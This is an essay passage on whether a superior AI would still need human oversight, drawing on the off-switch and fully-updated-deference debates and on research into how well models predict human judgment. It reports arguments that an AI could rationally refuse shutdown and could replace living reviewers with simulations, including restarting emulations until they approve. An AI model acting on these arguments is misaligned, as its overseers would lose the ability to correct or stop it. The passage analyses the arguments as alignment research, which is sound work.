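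In the example, if the AI has a 5% chance of being wrong and people are wrong 10% of the time, deferring to them is worth 8.05. If the AI could instead study people until it could tell good actions from bad ones 99.9% of the time, its decision would be worth 9.49. It should do that and then decide for itself, unless the study takes too long or costs too much.

Researchers at Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, call this the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains it with an AI that has three theories about what people want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When it starts making blue paperclips, a programmer screams and runs for the off switch, so the AI rules out that theory. It can now bet on one of the other two, with an even chance of being right, or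 let people switch it off and pursue their own goals. It should let them switch it off if they would then achieve more than half of what the AI could achieve if it knew the right answer. If a million theories remained instead of two, it should do so even if people would achieve only a tiny fraction of that.

But the AI's best option is to refuse to be switched off, ask people which they prefer, and then make that. An intelligent AI can foresee that it will eventually not need people's permission, so it has a reason to protect itself from the off switch now, while it is still unsure.

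*Astral Codex Ten* also published an exchange on this between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and one of Hadfield-Menell's co-authors. Russell replied that continuing to observe is an action, and people may object to it because the AI might be using up scarce resources or blocking a railway line. He said the AI should also ask permission to wait unless it is sure that waiting is harmless. Yudkowsky answered that an AI can stop asking once it expects that no further evidence would be worth the trouble of collecting, even if it isn't certain of anything.

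A comment in *Utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* agrees that an AI's uncertainty about its goals affects its behavior only while it can still learn more about them. But the commenter doesn't find this problem very compelling, and defenders of Russell's approach have explained why it might not matter. Suppose the AI reasons well and its theories include the truth about what people want. If it refuses to be switched off because it expects to serve people better than they would serve themselves, it is probably right and the people trying to switch it off are mistaken.

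That is a fair defence of the AI's behaviour, but it gives up the human check, because on this account people were useful as teachers and the AI no longer needs to learn from them.

Paul Christiano, who helped to develop the training of AI from human feedback, takes a position between the two. He agrees that uncertainty alone won't keep an AI open to correction once it has learned everything it can. Many researchers wanted an AI that accepts correction because they doubted that anyone could write a learning procedure that ends up with the right values. If the AI accepts correction only while it is uncertain, they still need that procedure. But he thinks there is room for optimism if it will be a long time before an AI has nothing left to learn. Russell, as Christiano understands him, hopes that the science of human thinking can keep pace with AI, so that each generation of AI has a good enough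 picture of what people want.

A successor might reach that point fairly soon for existing people and familiar choices. It would take longer if people kept changing their minds or faced choices nobody had faced before.

### Starting assumptions that learning can't correct

All of this changes if the AI starts with the wrong theories. Under Bayes's rule, new evidence multiplies the probability of each theory, so a theory that starts at zero stays at zero whatever the evidence.

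Suppose a successor considers only two theories of what people want from life, either as much pleasure as possible or as little suffering as possible, and gives each a 50% chance. In fact people also care about what they achieve. Someone tells the successor that their life has been painful and that they are glad to have lived it. The successor expects to hear this from 2% of people if the first theory is true and from 0.2% if the second is, so it now considers the first theory ten times as likely as the second. After three people have independently told it the same thing, it is 99.9% sure that people care only about pleasure, even though all three were trying to tell it that they care about something else.

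If the AI had given the true theory a one-in-a-million chance, and expected half of all people to say this if that theory were true, the same three people would have raised the theory's probability to about 3%, and five would have raised it to 95%. People can correct an AI that gives the true theory even a tiny probability, but not one that gives it none.

Russell argues that a sensible AI would never rule out the truth completely. Even if it did, he adds, a theory 0.1% away from the truth might still give people 99.9% of what they could have had, which is probably far more than they would manage by themselves. Yudkowsky expects a much worse result, because he thinks any learning rule people now know how to write would leave the AI, once it had finished learning, aiming at something far from human values. *Astral Codex Ten* doesn't take a side, but says they disagree about whether an AI could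 end up with a wrong picture of human values that nobody can correct.

If Yudkowsky is right, a human check would be most valuable here, but the successor would also be least likely to want one. It would have heard people's objections, explained them with its existing theories, and become more confident.

### Why a mind can't easily suspect this of itself

A successor might protect itself by allowing that its own assumptions may be wrong, but it is hard for it to state that possibility as a belief about itself.

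The philosopher Roy Sorensen pointed out that a consistent mind that knows its own beliefs can't think it is wrong about any particular one of them. I can say that someone else wrongly believes a bridge is safe, but if I say this of myself, I contradict my own belief that the bridge is safe.

Milder doubts have the same problem, as the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* shows. Suppose an AI is more than 99% sure that its plan is safe, and knows that it is this sure. It cannot consistently also think there is a 5% chance that it is this sure and mistaken. Since it knows how sure it is, that would mean a 5% chance that the plan is unsafe, and it has already put that chance below 1%. If it takes the doubt seriously, it has to become less sure that the plan is safe.

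Andy Egan and Adam Elga think that someone who gets evidence of their own unreliability should lower their confidence until they no longer think they are unreliable, and regard the problem as one they used to have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this does not explain the change in confidence. If I was unreliable only in the past, I have no reason to revise what I think now, and if I am still unreliable, I am back to the original contradiction.

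A poor record may not make a superior mind doubt itself as much as we would expect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemic Self-Doubt* mentions a result by the statistician Philip Dawid that a forecaster that obeys the rules of probability must not revise its forecasts because its record suggests they are systematically off. If it rained on only half of the days for which it gave a 70% chance of rain, it has to treat this as bad luck, however long the record is, because its forecasts already include everything it thinks it can learn from the record.

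These results apply to an idealised mind, and real minds can avoid them. Sherrilyn Roush's *Second Guessing* drops the usual requirements that a rational mind know its own beliefs perfectly and trust them as they stand, and offers rules for using information about one's own reliability without contradiction. A successor could also doubt its beliefs as a group. If it is 99.9% sure of each of a thousand beliefs, it should expect about one to be false, and should welcome anyone who can point out which.

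A superior mind can also know that it is bad at certain kinds of question, just as colour-blind people know not to trust their own eyes about red and green. They learn this because other people agree with each other and disagree with them, and because they sometimes make mistakes, such as buying the wrong colour of paint. A superior mind could learn the same way if its bridges fell down. It would have a harder time discovering errors in its aims, because they wouldn't cause such obvious failures.

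The successor's remaining option is to set aside some probability for theories it hasn't thought of. That would stop it from becoming completely certain, but an unstated theory doesn't predict anything. The successor can't say how likely people would be to object if such a theory were true, so it can't tell how much their objections support the theory or what to do about them.

Its designers could fill the gap by telling it that if people object strongly enough, one of these unknown theories is probably true, and people know better than it does. But the successor would then want to find out what people know and act on that. To keep deferring, it would have to believe that its conclusions will be wrong even after it corrects for its own errors, except for the conclusion that it should stop when people object. Decision theorists discuss a similar puzzle in which Death, who predicts people's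 choices almost perfectly, tells a man in Damascus that they will meet tomorrow. Wherever the man decides to be, in Damascus or Aleppo, he has reason to think that Death will be there too. Decision theories differ on what he should do, and nobody has shown how to give an AI a stable version of this kind of self-doubt.

It might be easier to train an AI to value deference for its own sake. Christiano thinks AI could plausibly learn this well enough that the whole problem would not matter. Such an AI would stop when people told it to, even if it was sure they were wrong. But it would defer because its makers gave it that value, and a successor without the value would not acquire it by doubting itself.

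## If an AI could simulate human reasoning, what would living people add?

A successor AI that doubted itself enough to want a human opinion might be able to predict that opinion instead of asking for it. Over 10,000 decisions, the sharp alarm (the person who catches 90 of an AI's 100 errors) objects 189 times. If the successor can list those 189 decisions in advance, it can recheck them without consulting the person. Hearing the objections would then have no value, because the successor has already taken them into account and they couldn't change its decisions.

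The simulation reply applies even if people's judgment is as independent and perceptive as anyone hopes, because a living person's answer would still be worthless to a mind that already knew what the person would say. Some defenders of keeping people accept this. The blog post *Why Would a Superintelligence Want to Keep Us Around?* (2026) argues that unpredictable human behaviour could show a superintelligence where its model of the world fails. But it concedes that the AI might not need real people if it could simulate them with complete fidelity using negligible resources.

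### Predicting a person and copying one

A simulation of a person could be a predictive model or an emulation. A predictive model outputs what the person would probably say, without reproducing how they think. Examples range from a pollster's formula that estimates votes from age and income to a language model that answers survey questions in the role of a particular person. An emulation reproduces the person's reasoning closely enough to give the same answers for the same reasons. It might be a working copy of a brain on a computer, which nobody has yet made for a human.

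The difference is very large for a small program that Turing wrote for the Manchester computer (Turing, 1950). It took a sixteen-digit number and replied with another within two seconds. Turing defied anyone to learn enough from these replies to predict the program's reply to an untried number. Anyone with a copy of the program could find that reply in two seconds by running it. A predictive model would have only the earlier replies to learn from, while an emulation would be a copy of the program.

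People are much easier to predict than Turing's program, at least on familiar questions. A check has to work on the unfamiliar ones too.

### A hazard missing from the data

When a successor AI predicts what people would conclude, it works from its own picture of the world, so the prediction can't reflect anything that picture leaves out.

Suppose a successor AI plans to connect a town to a new water source. Its records cover the flow, the hardness and forty known contaminants, and every reading is fine. It knows from experience that 1 source in 100 has a fault that people would notice but its records omit. This source is one of them, because its water gives off hydrogen sulphide, a gas that smells of rotten eggs and can be dangerous in a closed bathroom. The successor has no instrument that detects the gas.

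Suppose a resident who runs a hot bath objects 90% of the time if the water has such a fault and 5% if it doesn't. An objection is 18 times as likely when the fault is present, so one objection raises the chance of a fault from 1% to about 15%. A second resident who objects independently raises it to about 77%.

The simulated residents are based only on the records, which look the same whether or not the gas is there. The same small share of them will object either way, so their answers leave the chance of a fault at 1%, even if the successor simulates ten million of them.

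Information theorists call the general rule the data processing inequality. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, write it as

I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

where W is the thing we want to know about, X is data about it, Y is anything calculated from that data, and I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Here W is the water, X is the records and Y is the simulated verdict. No calculation on the records can reveal more about the water than the records themselves do.

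An AI can also misjudge what people want if its model leaves out something they care about. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) simulates a robot that takes orders from an imperfect human. The robot uses the orders to estimate how much the human cares about each feature of an outcome, then takes the action that is best according to that estimate. It served the human better than a robot that always obeyed when its list of features was complete, even if the list also included irrelevant ones. When features were missing, it disobeyed too often and could do worse than the obedient robot.

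Milli and colleagues also found a way for the robot to notice that its list of features is incomplete. With a complete list, it can nearly always find preferences that would explain a single order, so if it often can't, something is probably missing and it should simply obey. When features were missing in their simulations, a robot that used its first ten orders for this test did better than one that skipped it. When no features were missing, it did just as well. The test depends on orders from outside the robot's own model, because an imaginary human whose preferences came from the robot's list would hardly ever give an order that the list couldn't explain.

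Emulations avoid part of this problem, because the successor could give them its raw observations instead of its own summary and let them notice whatever a person would. The four AI models that accepted the fake picture of burnt toast and fresh tomatoes were given the full image, so an emulated diner shown the same image could have rejected it as easily as a living one did.

Emulating a resident wouldn't help with the water, because nobody recorded the smell. But people have a limited number of senses, and a successor could presumably learn to copy all of them. It could then put the emulated resident in a robot body to run the bath and smell the water. So the missing-factor argument is strong against predictive models, but it works against emulations only until the successor can give them human senses and send them wherever people would have gone.

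### Checking a simulation against living people

The successor would also need to check that its simulation was accurate, which it could do only by comparing the simulation's answers with living people's. The people's answers would have to be new, because a model may have memorised old ones.

Past agreement is good evidence only about questions like those already compared. Suppose the successor picks 10,000 questions at random from a fixed set, and its simulation matches people on all of them. The successor can then be 95% confident that the simulation fails on fewer than about 3 in 10,000 questions from that set, but it has learned much less about other kinds of question. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that when researchers use language models in place of experimental subjects, a good match in one setting can't guarantee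 that the model has no systematic errors in the next.

A simulation's high overall accuracy can also hide the failures that matter most. Suppose the successor is wrong on 1 decision in 100, and people would catch a tenth of its errors. Useful human objections then come up on 1 decision in 1,000, so a simulation that predicts people correctly 99.9% of the time could miss every one of them. This is plausible because the same mind makes the decision and runs the simulation, so a false belief that spoils one is likely to spoil the other.

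When errors follow a pattern, even a small share of them can badly skew an estimate. Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration in which a model's labels were 90% accurate, but an estimate based on them was off by roughly 30%. Ranges that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only about 40% of the time.

The successor can answer that it needs only a few living people to correct such errors. Hullman and colleagues describe statistical methods that combine many simulated answers with a few real ones. In the simplest version, the successor might simulate a million residents and find that 5% object to the new water. It then asks 200 living residents, and 45% object, where its simulation of those 200 had predicted 5%. It adds the 40-point difference to the figure for the simulated million and gets 45%. The corrected figure is right on average, however bad the simulation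 is.

A better simulation reduces the number of living people needed. If r is the correlation between simulated and real answers, the simulation explains a share r² of the differences between people. With unlimited simulated answers, n living people then give as precise an average as n/(1−r²) people would without the simulation. At a correlation of 0.9, 200 people give an average as precise as about 1,050 would alone, and at 0.99, as precise as about 10,000 would. The gains so far are much smaller. In a study of moral dilemmas that Hullman and colleagues describe, adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones gave the precision of at most 11,275 human ones.

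So even an excellent simulation needs some people, but perhaps only a few hundred. That is enough to measure average opinion, but too few to reliably find a rare insight. If 1 person in 10,000 would notice a particular fault, a random sample of 200 has only a 2% chance of including one of them. The successor would have to ask roughly 30,000 people for a 95% chance.

Even then, the useful objection could be hard to find. If 1% of those 30,000 people objected by mistake, they would raise about 300 false alarms for every three people who noticed the fault. The larger population helps only if the people who notice something can give a reason the successor can check.

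### What a mind can learn from its own simulation

If the successor has to run a simulation to find out what people would say, then it didn't already know, contrary to the simulation reply. Turing thought philosophers and mathematicians were especially prone to assume that a mind sees all the consequences of a fact as soon as it learns the fact. Frank Nelson Cole spent three years of Sundays looking for the two factors of a number, even though the number itself determined what they were.

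This doesn't contradict the data processing inequality, which describes what an observer with unlimited computing power could learn. Finzi and colleagues show that for an observer with limited computing power, calculation can reveal information that was in the data but out of reach. In one experiment, they trained language models to predict the output of three simple programs, each of which updates a row of 64 cells 48 times using a rule that fits in a table of eight entries. The models mastered the first program quickly, made no progress on the second, and kept improving slowly on the third as they got more computing power. So even when a system is extremely simple, there may be no practical way to predict it except by running it.

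Philosophers of science disagree about how much a simulation can teach the person who built it. Morgan (2005) argues in *Experiments versus models* that an economic model can surprise its builder, but that the builder can always trace the surprise back to something in the model. An experiment on real people can also confound the experimenter by producing behaviour that existing theory can't explain. One of her examples is cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player would do better by betraying the other. Such behaviour can appear only if the experiment leaves people free to act in ways the experimenter didn't expect.

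Parke (2014), in *Experiments, simulations, and epistemic privilege*, argues that experiments have no general advantage over simulations and that the context determines which method teaches more. Currie (2017), in *The Argument from Surprise*, distinguishes surprises that come from new observations from those that come from combining things we already know. An emulation running on the successor's existing data could surprise it by combining what it already knows, but could provide surprises from new observations only if the successor also gave it those observations.

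All this helps the case for human reasoning more than the case for keeping people. If the successor has to run a person's reasoning to learn where it leads, it learns something it had not worked out by its own methods, but it can learn the same thing from an emulation.

A successor AI might also be able to run a great many emulations of people. When Schwitzgebel says in *Humble Superintelligence* that there may be no shortcut to predicting another mind, he is discussing two superintelligences, each of which would need its full capacity to keep up with the other. There may be no shortcut to predicting people either, but simulating a person's reasoning step by step could take only a tiny part of a successor's capacity. Similarly, Turing's program took only two seconds to run, even though no one could predict its new replies from earlier ones.

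*AI Needs Us?*, a forum post, argues that chaos would make any simulation of human reasoning fail. Predicting the ninth collision in a game of snooker requires accounting for the gravitational pull of someone standing next to the table, and human society is far more complicated. The post concludes that a superintelligence would have to watch real people to learn what they do.

A superior AI could get a useful second opinion from a simulated person without predicting exactly what the real person would say, because it needs only the kind of objection that person might raise. Turing made a similar point about an older type of calculating machine whose answers were slightly inexact. A digital computer couldn't predict the machine's exact answer for the value of pi, but it could choose at random among values from 3.12 to 3.16 with suitable probabilities, and an observer would find it very hard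 to tell the two machines apart. Similarly, the history of an emulated town would soon diverge from that of the real one, but its residents could still find fault with a plan for the water supply.

### People who go on learning

A simulation describes people as they were when the AI made it. A perfect emulation of a surgeon from 1840 would see no problem in operating with unwashed hands, while a surgeon in 1890 might have been horrified. People keep inventing new ideas and arguing about them, so a model that was once accurate can go out of date.

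Emulations could also learn. After fifty more years of evidence and arguments with colleagues, the emulated surgeon might start washing his hands too. But he would need evidence from the real world. If the successor put him in a simulated hospital, patients would die only of causes the successor had included, so he could never discover one it had missed. Emulated people would need their own instruments and contact with the real world for the same reason living people would.

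How closely the successor should keep up with people depends on its aims. If it wants to serve people, it needs to know what they want now. If it only wants someone to catch its factual errors, a checker with outdated opinions may be good enough, and changes in human opinion matter only when they lead to new kinds of objection.

One commenter on *AI Needs Us?* says that an AI would need some real people to calibrate its simulations, but not once it had succeeded. The post's author doubts that it could succeed, because humanity is too complex to simulate perfectly without observing real people. The commenter replies that even if simulation is possible, it would have to be checked against the original. A successor could do without people if it could finish calibrating its simulations. But if people and the successor's questions both keep changing, it would have to keep comparing its simulations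 with real people, which it couldn't do after getting rid of them.

### Dissent from people who mean it

The philosopher John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that we can't do justice to the other side's arguments by hearing them from our own teachers. We have to hear them "from persons who actually believe them", who will do their utmost to defend them. He also asked how we can know that our answer to an objection is satisfactory if the objectors have no chance to show that it isn't. (He made an exception for mathematics, where he thought all the argument was on one side.)

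Mill's question about answers raises a serious problem for predictive models. The model's predictions come from the successor's understanding of the objection, so if the successor has misunderstood it, the model will probably predict that the objector would accept a bad answer. A living objector could point out the misunderstanding and restate the objection.

Psychologists have tested whether a dissenter's sincerity matters. Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which participants discussed how much compensation to award in a case. Some met a dissenter who supposedly believed the award should be higher, and others met one whom the experimenter had asked to play devil's advocate. Both dissenters made the same arguments, so any difference in participants' responses had to come from what they believed about the dissenter.

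Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate and found that the sincere dissenter led people to produce more and better solutions. They note that in an earlier study, a devil's advocate mostly led people to bolster their original opinion. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. Real disagreement within a group did more than a devil's advocate to prevent a one-sided search for information.

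These experiments show how people respond to arguments, and a successor may respond differently. If people find the same argument more persuasive from a believer than from a role-player, they are giving too little weight to the role-player or perhaps too much to the believer. A successor could avoid this by judging the argument on its merits.

Mill also thought that where an important truth has no real opponents, we should imagine some and give them the strongest arguments that "the most skilful devil's advocate can conjure up". A superior mind would presumably be very good at this, but it can give an imaginary opponent only the arguments it can think of, and a human check is meant to find the others.

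An emulation is a much better substitute. It would object because it thought the plan was wrong, and it would keep objecting until an answer satisfied it.

### Is an emulation a human mind?

If an emulation gives the same answers as a person for the same reasons, its judgment is human in every way that matters to a check. A successor that relied on emulations instead of biological people would still accept that it needs human judgment. It would reject only the last premise of the argument for a human check, that nothing else can do the same job with fewer resources.

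Whether an emulation would also be a living person is a harder question. The novelist Iain M. Banks, whom *AI Needs Us?* quotes at length, imagined superintelligent AIs that sometimes have to simulate people in detail to get useful predictions. In his account, these simulated people must hope and suffer to react convincingly, and switching them off would amount to genocide. Some philosophers think only a biological brain can be conscious. If they are right, an emulation could give human answers without feeling anything.

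The successor could use the emulations' answers without settling whether the emulations are people. If they are, a successor that uses them has kept some people, though it could leave them switched off between questions. If they are not, the successor could still draw on human judgment when no people are left.

Emulations would even be better than living people at staying independent, because the successor could restart them from a saved state before each question so that they never picked up its opinions. But it could also keep restarting them and giving them slightly different explanations of its plan until they approved. And if it always used the same saved minds, every check would have the same blind spots.

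A successor couldn't make its first emulations without living people, and it would then need those people to test whether the emulations reasoned like the originals. Eliminating the originals afterwards would save very little if Turchin's estimate of the material needed to house humanity is roughly right. It would also remove the only independent way to find out that the emulations were wrong.

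## How well can AI predict human judgment so far?

Nobody has emulated a human brain, so every existing stand-in for human judgment is a predictive model. The best models estimate people's average answer fairly well but a particular person's answer rather badly. A human check on AI depends mostly on particular people, because the person who spots the fault in a plan usually doesn't give the average answer.

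### Choices in psychology experiments

In *Centaur* (2024; final version in *Nature*, 2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues further trained Meta's language model Llama 3.1 on the choices of about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. They wrote out each experiment as text, including every choice a participant made and what happened next, and trained the model to fill in the choices.

They then tested it on people they had left out of the training. Centaur typically gave the choice a person made a probability of about 64% (converted from their logarithmic scores), compared with 56% for the original Llama and 57% for the specialised models that psychologists had built for each kind of task. Centaur also handled changes to the experiments, such as a story about magic carpets instead of spaceships. On logic questions, which its training had left out, it typically gave people's actual answers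 a probability of 19%, compared with Llama's 15%.

These scores come from models that predict one choice at a time and are shown the person's real earlier choices, which is easier than it sounds. Suppose one slot machine pays out 80% of the time and another 20%, and after 50 rounds their payout rates swap. A model that always predicts that people will repeat their last choice will usually be right. But if it had to generate every choice itself, it would never change machines, even after the swap.

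In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) had Centaur play this game by itself. It switched only weakly after the swap, and in some runs not at all. Their benchmark for this game was a standard mathematical model of learning, not real people. The two teams disagree about another slot-machine game. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur explored its options much as people do, while Namazova and colleagues found that it missed the pattern the game was designed to reveal.

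*Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025) tested Centaur on four tasks with the instructions either deleted or replaced by an order to always answer J. Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models did on all four tasks, though less well than with the right instructions. It was probably relying in part on patterns in the sequence of choices, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate. A model like that would make a poor reviewer because its verdict would depend too little on the plan's content.

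Other critics say that Centaur doesn't work like a human mind at all. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that the model lacks the most basic limits of human thinking, so it behaves in wildly implausible ways when experimenters make simple changes to a task. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) compares it to someone who reads a story about an experiment and guesses how the story continues, without taking part in the experiment. Such a model may be good enough for a successor that only needs to predict what people will say, but understanding the reasons behind a human objection requires something closer to an emulation.

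### The average person and a particular one

In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) tried to model specific individuals. An AI interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each about their lives and opinions. A language model then read each person's full transcript and answered questions as that person. On 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, the model picked the person's answer 69% of the time. People who retook the survey two weeks later repeated their answers 81% of the time, so Park and colleagues gave the model a score of 85% (69 divided by 81).

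Models given only a person's age, gender, race and politics scored 71%. In a revised version of the paper, models scored 74% with demographic facts alone, 83% with interviews alone, and 86% with interviews and surveys together. So most of the score came from knowing what similar people usually say.

A model can score well at predicting people's judgments without being able to tell those people apart at all. If three people rate a plan 4, 5 and 6 out of 7, a model that predicts 5 for all of them is off by less than a point on average, but it can't identify the one with doubts.

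Later studies tested for this problem. They used digital twins, which in this research are language models given a long record of one person's answers and told to answer as that person would. The best-known twins come from *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of more than 2,000 Americans' answers to over 500 questions. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) compared these twins with a much cruder method, predicting that everyone would give the average answer to each question. The twins scored 72.7% for accuracy, and the average answer scored 75.6%. The average answer also beat the language model in the paper's other three datasets.

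In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), Peng, Gui and colleagues invited the same Americans back for 19 new studies, which measured 164 outcomes such as willingness to share a news article. The twins' answers were 74.8% accurate, compared with 73.4% for the same language model with no information about the person and 62.9% for random answers. For a typical outcome, the correlation between people's answers and their twins' was 0.20, so the twins accounted for about 4% of the differences between people.

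Some of those differences are noise, since people change their answers for no lasting reason. Ahn and colleagues measured this noise using questions that people had answered twice, about four weeks apart. They found that 61% of the variation between people was stable, and that the twins captured only about 5%.

Most of the stable variation was specific to one person and one question. A general description of someone's personality wouldn't reveal that they like jazz more than most people do, or cilantro less. The twins captured about 10% of this variation, while the person's own earlier answer to the same question captured 58%. Objections to a successor's plans would presumably be specific in the same way, since each is one person's reaction to one plan.

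The twins captured roughly a quarter of this variation on questions about support for policies, but less than 1% on the remaining questions. The records held more information than the twins used. A simple statistical method explained about 15% of the differences between people from the same records, but it first had to learn from other people's answers to the question, so it couldn't have predicted answers to a question that nobody had yet answered.

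### Disagreement gets flattened

Models usually make people look more alike than they are. In Peng and colleagues' studies, the twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. In three of Ahn and colleagues' four datasets, the models' answers to a typical question had 49% to 63% of the spread of people's answers. In the fourth, a political survey, the spread was about the same as people's.

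A narrower spread needn't affect the average, but it can remove most of the rare objections. Suppose people's ratings of a plan follow a bell curve, and everyone whose rating is more than two standard deviations below the average objects. About 23 people in 1,000 will object. If a model gets the average right but has only 63% of the spread, fewer than one simulated person in 1,000 will object.

Peng and colleagues trained one model further on people's earlier answers, and Ahn and colleagues found that this raised the spread of its answers from 63% to 93% of the human level. But the model became worse at predicting how particular people would answer particular questions. A successor using this model might see a realistic number of objections but couldn't rely on them to learn what the real objectors had noticed.

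The twins also resembled the underlying AI too much. On a scale from 0 to 1, their answers differed by 0.25 on average from those of the people they imitated, but by only 0.18 from those of the same language model when it wasn't imitating anyone. They also tended to correctly answer factual questions that people got wrong. A successor that consulted twins like these would mostly get answers that matched its own opinion.

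The most promising results of 2026 come from Chiron, a language model trained specifically on human data (Ye, Huo and colleagues, *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, 2026). To teach it realistic disagreement, the researchers created simulated respondents whose answers matched the averages and spreads in published experiments. On experiments kept out of its training, Chiron's estimates of how strongly people would react had 82% to 94% less error than those of leading general-purpose models. It also predicted individuals' answers correctly 50% of the time, compared with 39% to 42% for the general-purpose models. Some of that improvement may come from predicting typical answers better, rather than predicting how individuals differ, because this measure of accuracy doesn't separate the two.

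### Familiar questions and new ones

A model can seem good at predicting people because the results were already in its training data. The twins in Peng and colleagues' studies showed a strong default effect, the tendency to stay with the preselected option, in a classic experiment that psychologists have written about for years. They didn't show it in a new experiment on the same effect.

Ahn and colleagues found a similar gap in a model trained on 170 social science experiments. It explained 7.6% of the differences between people in those experiments but only 0.7% in 40 others. An ordinary model without that training explained 1.8% in the same 40.

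Averages are easier to predict on new questions. In a 2026 *Nature* study, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, predict the results of 70 American experiments with almost 120,000 participants. The predictions remained accurate for experiments not yet public when the model's training data ended. Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, notes that GPT-4 ranked the likely effects of different messages well but put the effects at about twice their real size. Combined forecasts from GPT-4 and people were more accurate than either alone.

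Stronger models should predict human judgment better. Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026) found in *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* that most predictions of opinions and choices improve as models grow, especially for groups well represented in English text online. Larger models were no better at reproducing some human biases, including people's dislike of risk. But all the models in the study were fairly small by current standards, so these exceptions may not hold for larger ones.

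### How many living people is a model worth?

In *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured how many people a language model is worth as a source of public opinion. A model is worth 20 people if its estimates are as accurate, on average, as a poll of 20 people chosen at random. A poll that small is typically off by about 11 percentage points on an evenly split yes-or-no question.

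On 961 questions from older surveys, sixteen models were worth 6 to 23 people each, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 did best. On 250 questions from polls in October and November 2026, too recent for any of the models to have seen, the models were worth 7 to 49 people each. But most of the new polls came from the United States and Western Europe, where all the models do better. Even the best model's accuracy was very uneven, and a tenth of the older questions accounted for half of its squared error.

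If a model predicts a poll's result as accurately as asking 23 people would, combining it with a poll of 100 people is as accurate as polling 123. The benefit of adding the model therefore shrinks as the poll grows, from a lot with five people to almost nothing with ten thousand.

The worth of several models doesn't add up in the same way, because they share most of their errors. Together, the sixteen models were worth 25 people on the older questions, compared with 207 if their errors had been independent. When the best model was wrong by more than five percentage points, the second-best was wrong in the same direction 93% of the time.

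On a weekly American poll, Claude Fable 5.2 alone predicted the results as well as a sample of 31 people would. Adding twelve other models raised this to 33 people. Showing Claude people's real answers to half of the poll's questions helped much more, raising the figure to about 50 on the other half. Results from other pollsters in the same week barely helped.

Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, approached the same problem by working out how many simulated answers a researcher can safely treat as real. Suppose 40% of people support a plan, but 60% of a model's simulated people do. With five simulated answers, the margin of error is so wide that it will probably include the true figure, but with a thousand, it narrows around 60% and excludes the true figure. They test a model on questions with known answers to find the largest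 number of simulated answers whose margin of error still reliably includes the truth. On yes-or-no questions, they interpret this as the number of real people the model is equivalent to.

Both methods treat a model as a small poll. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a model's predictions alongside real answers and corrects for the difference between them. The successor that simulated a million residents and used 200 real ones to correct the result applied a simple version of this technique.

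How much predictions reduce the number of living people the successor needs to ask depends on r, the correlation between predicted and real answers. With unlimited predictions, the successor needs living people only to estimate the part of the answers that the predictions don't account for, which is 1 − r² of the variance.

A poll that would otherwise need 1,000 people therefore needs 1,000 × (1 − r²):

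| Correlation between predicted and real answers | Living people still needed |
|---|---|
| 0.20 (digital twins in new studies) | 960 |
| 0.33 (the best result in Ahn and colleagues' four datasets) | about 890 |
| 0.78 (a perfect model of people's stable opinions) | about 390 |
| 0.90 | 190 |
| 0.99 | 20 |

The figure of 0.78 comes from the questions that people answered twice. Only 61% of the variation between people's answers was stable, so even with a model that perfectly predicted everyone's lasting opinions, about 390 people would still be needed in place of 1,000. Reducing that number further would require predicting why people's answers change from one month to the next. The number needed reaches zero only if the correlation is 1.

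### A second opinion from the same mind

A successor could also try to supply the second opinion itself, without modelling anyone. Edward Vul and Harold Pashler tested how well this works for people in *Measuring the Crowd Within* (2008). They asked people factual questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, and later surprised them by asking for a second guess. The average of the two guesses was more accurate than either one. But a second guess made immediately helped only about a tenth as much as another person's guess would have, and one made three weeks later helped about a third as much.

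In *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind* (2009), Stefan Herzog and Ralph Hertwig asked people for the dates of historical events. They told some of them to assume that their first answer was wrong, think of reasons why, and then guess again. A second guess made this way gave roughly half the benefit of another person's guess, while simply guessing again hardly helped.

Averaging two guesses can cancel only the errors that differ between them. Random errors usually differ, but a false belief affects both guesses. This is true of any mind, although a successor could benefit from averaging much more or much less than a person does. It could erase its memory of the first guess and make a completely fresh second one. But if its random errors were already rare, a fresh guess would correct little, just as asking GPT-6.2 Astra the same easy question four times corrected almost nothing.

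A superior mind's search for reasons it might be wrong is more promising, because it could think of far more reasons than a person can. But it couldn't think of a reason that depended on something missing from its understanding of the world.

Nemeth and colleagues' work on devil's advocates doesn't settle whether a successor AI could rely on assigned dissenters instead of sincere ones. That depends partly on whether sincere dissenters come up with better objections, which the experiment couldn't test because both kinds of dissenter made the same arguments.

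The limits of today's predictive models may not apply to a successor either. It could know far more about each person than 500 survey answers and make much better use of what it knew. But the best predictor in these studies was a person's own earlier answer to the same question, and no such answer exists for a question nobody has been asked. A successor's most important plans would probably raise many such questions.

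## Could a superior mind build better checkers than people?

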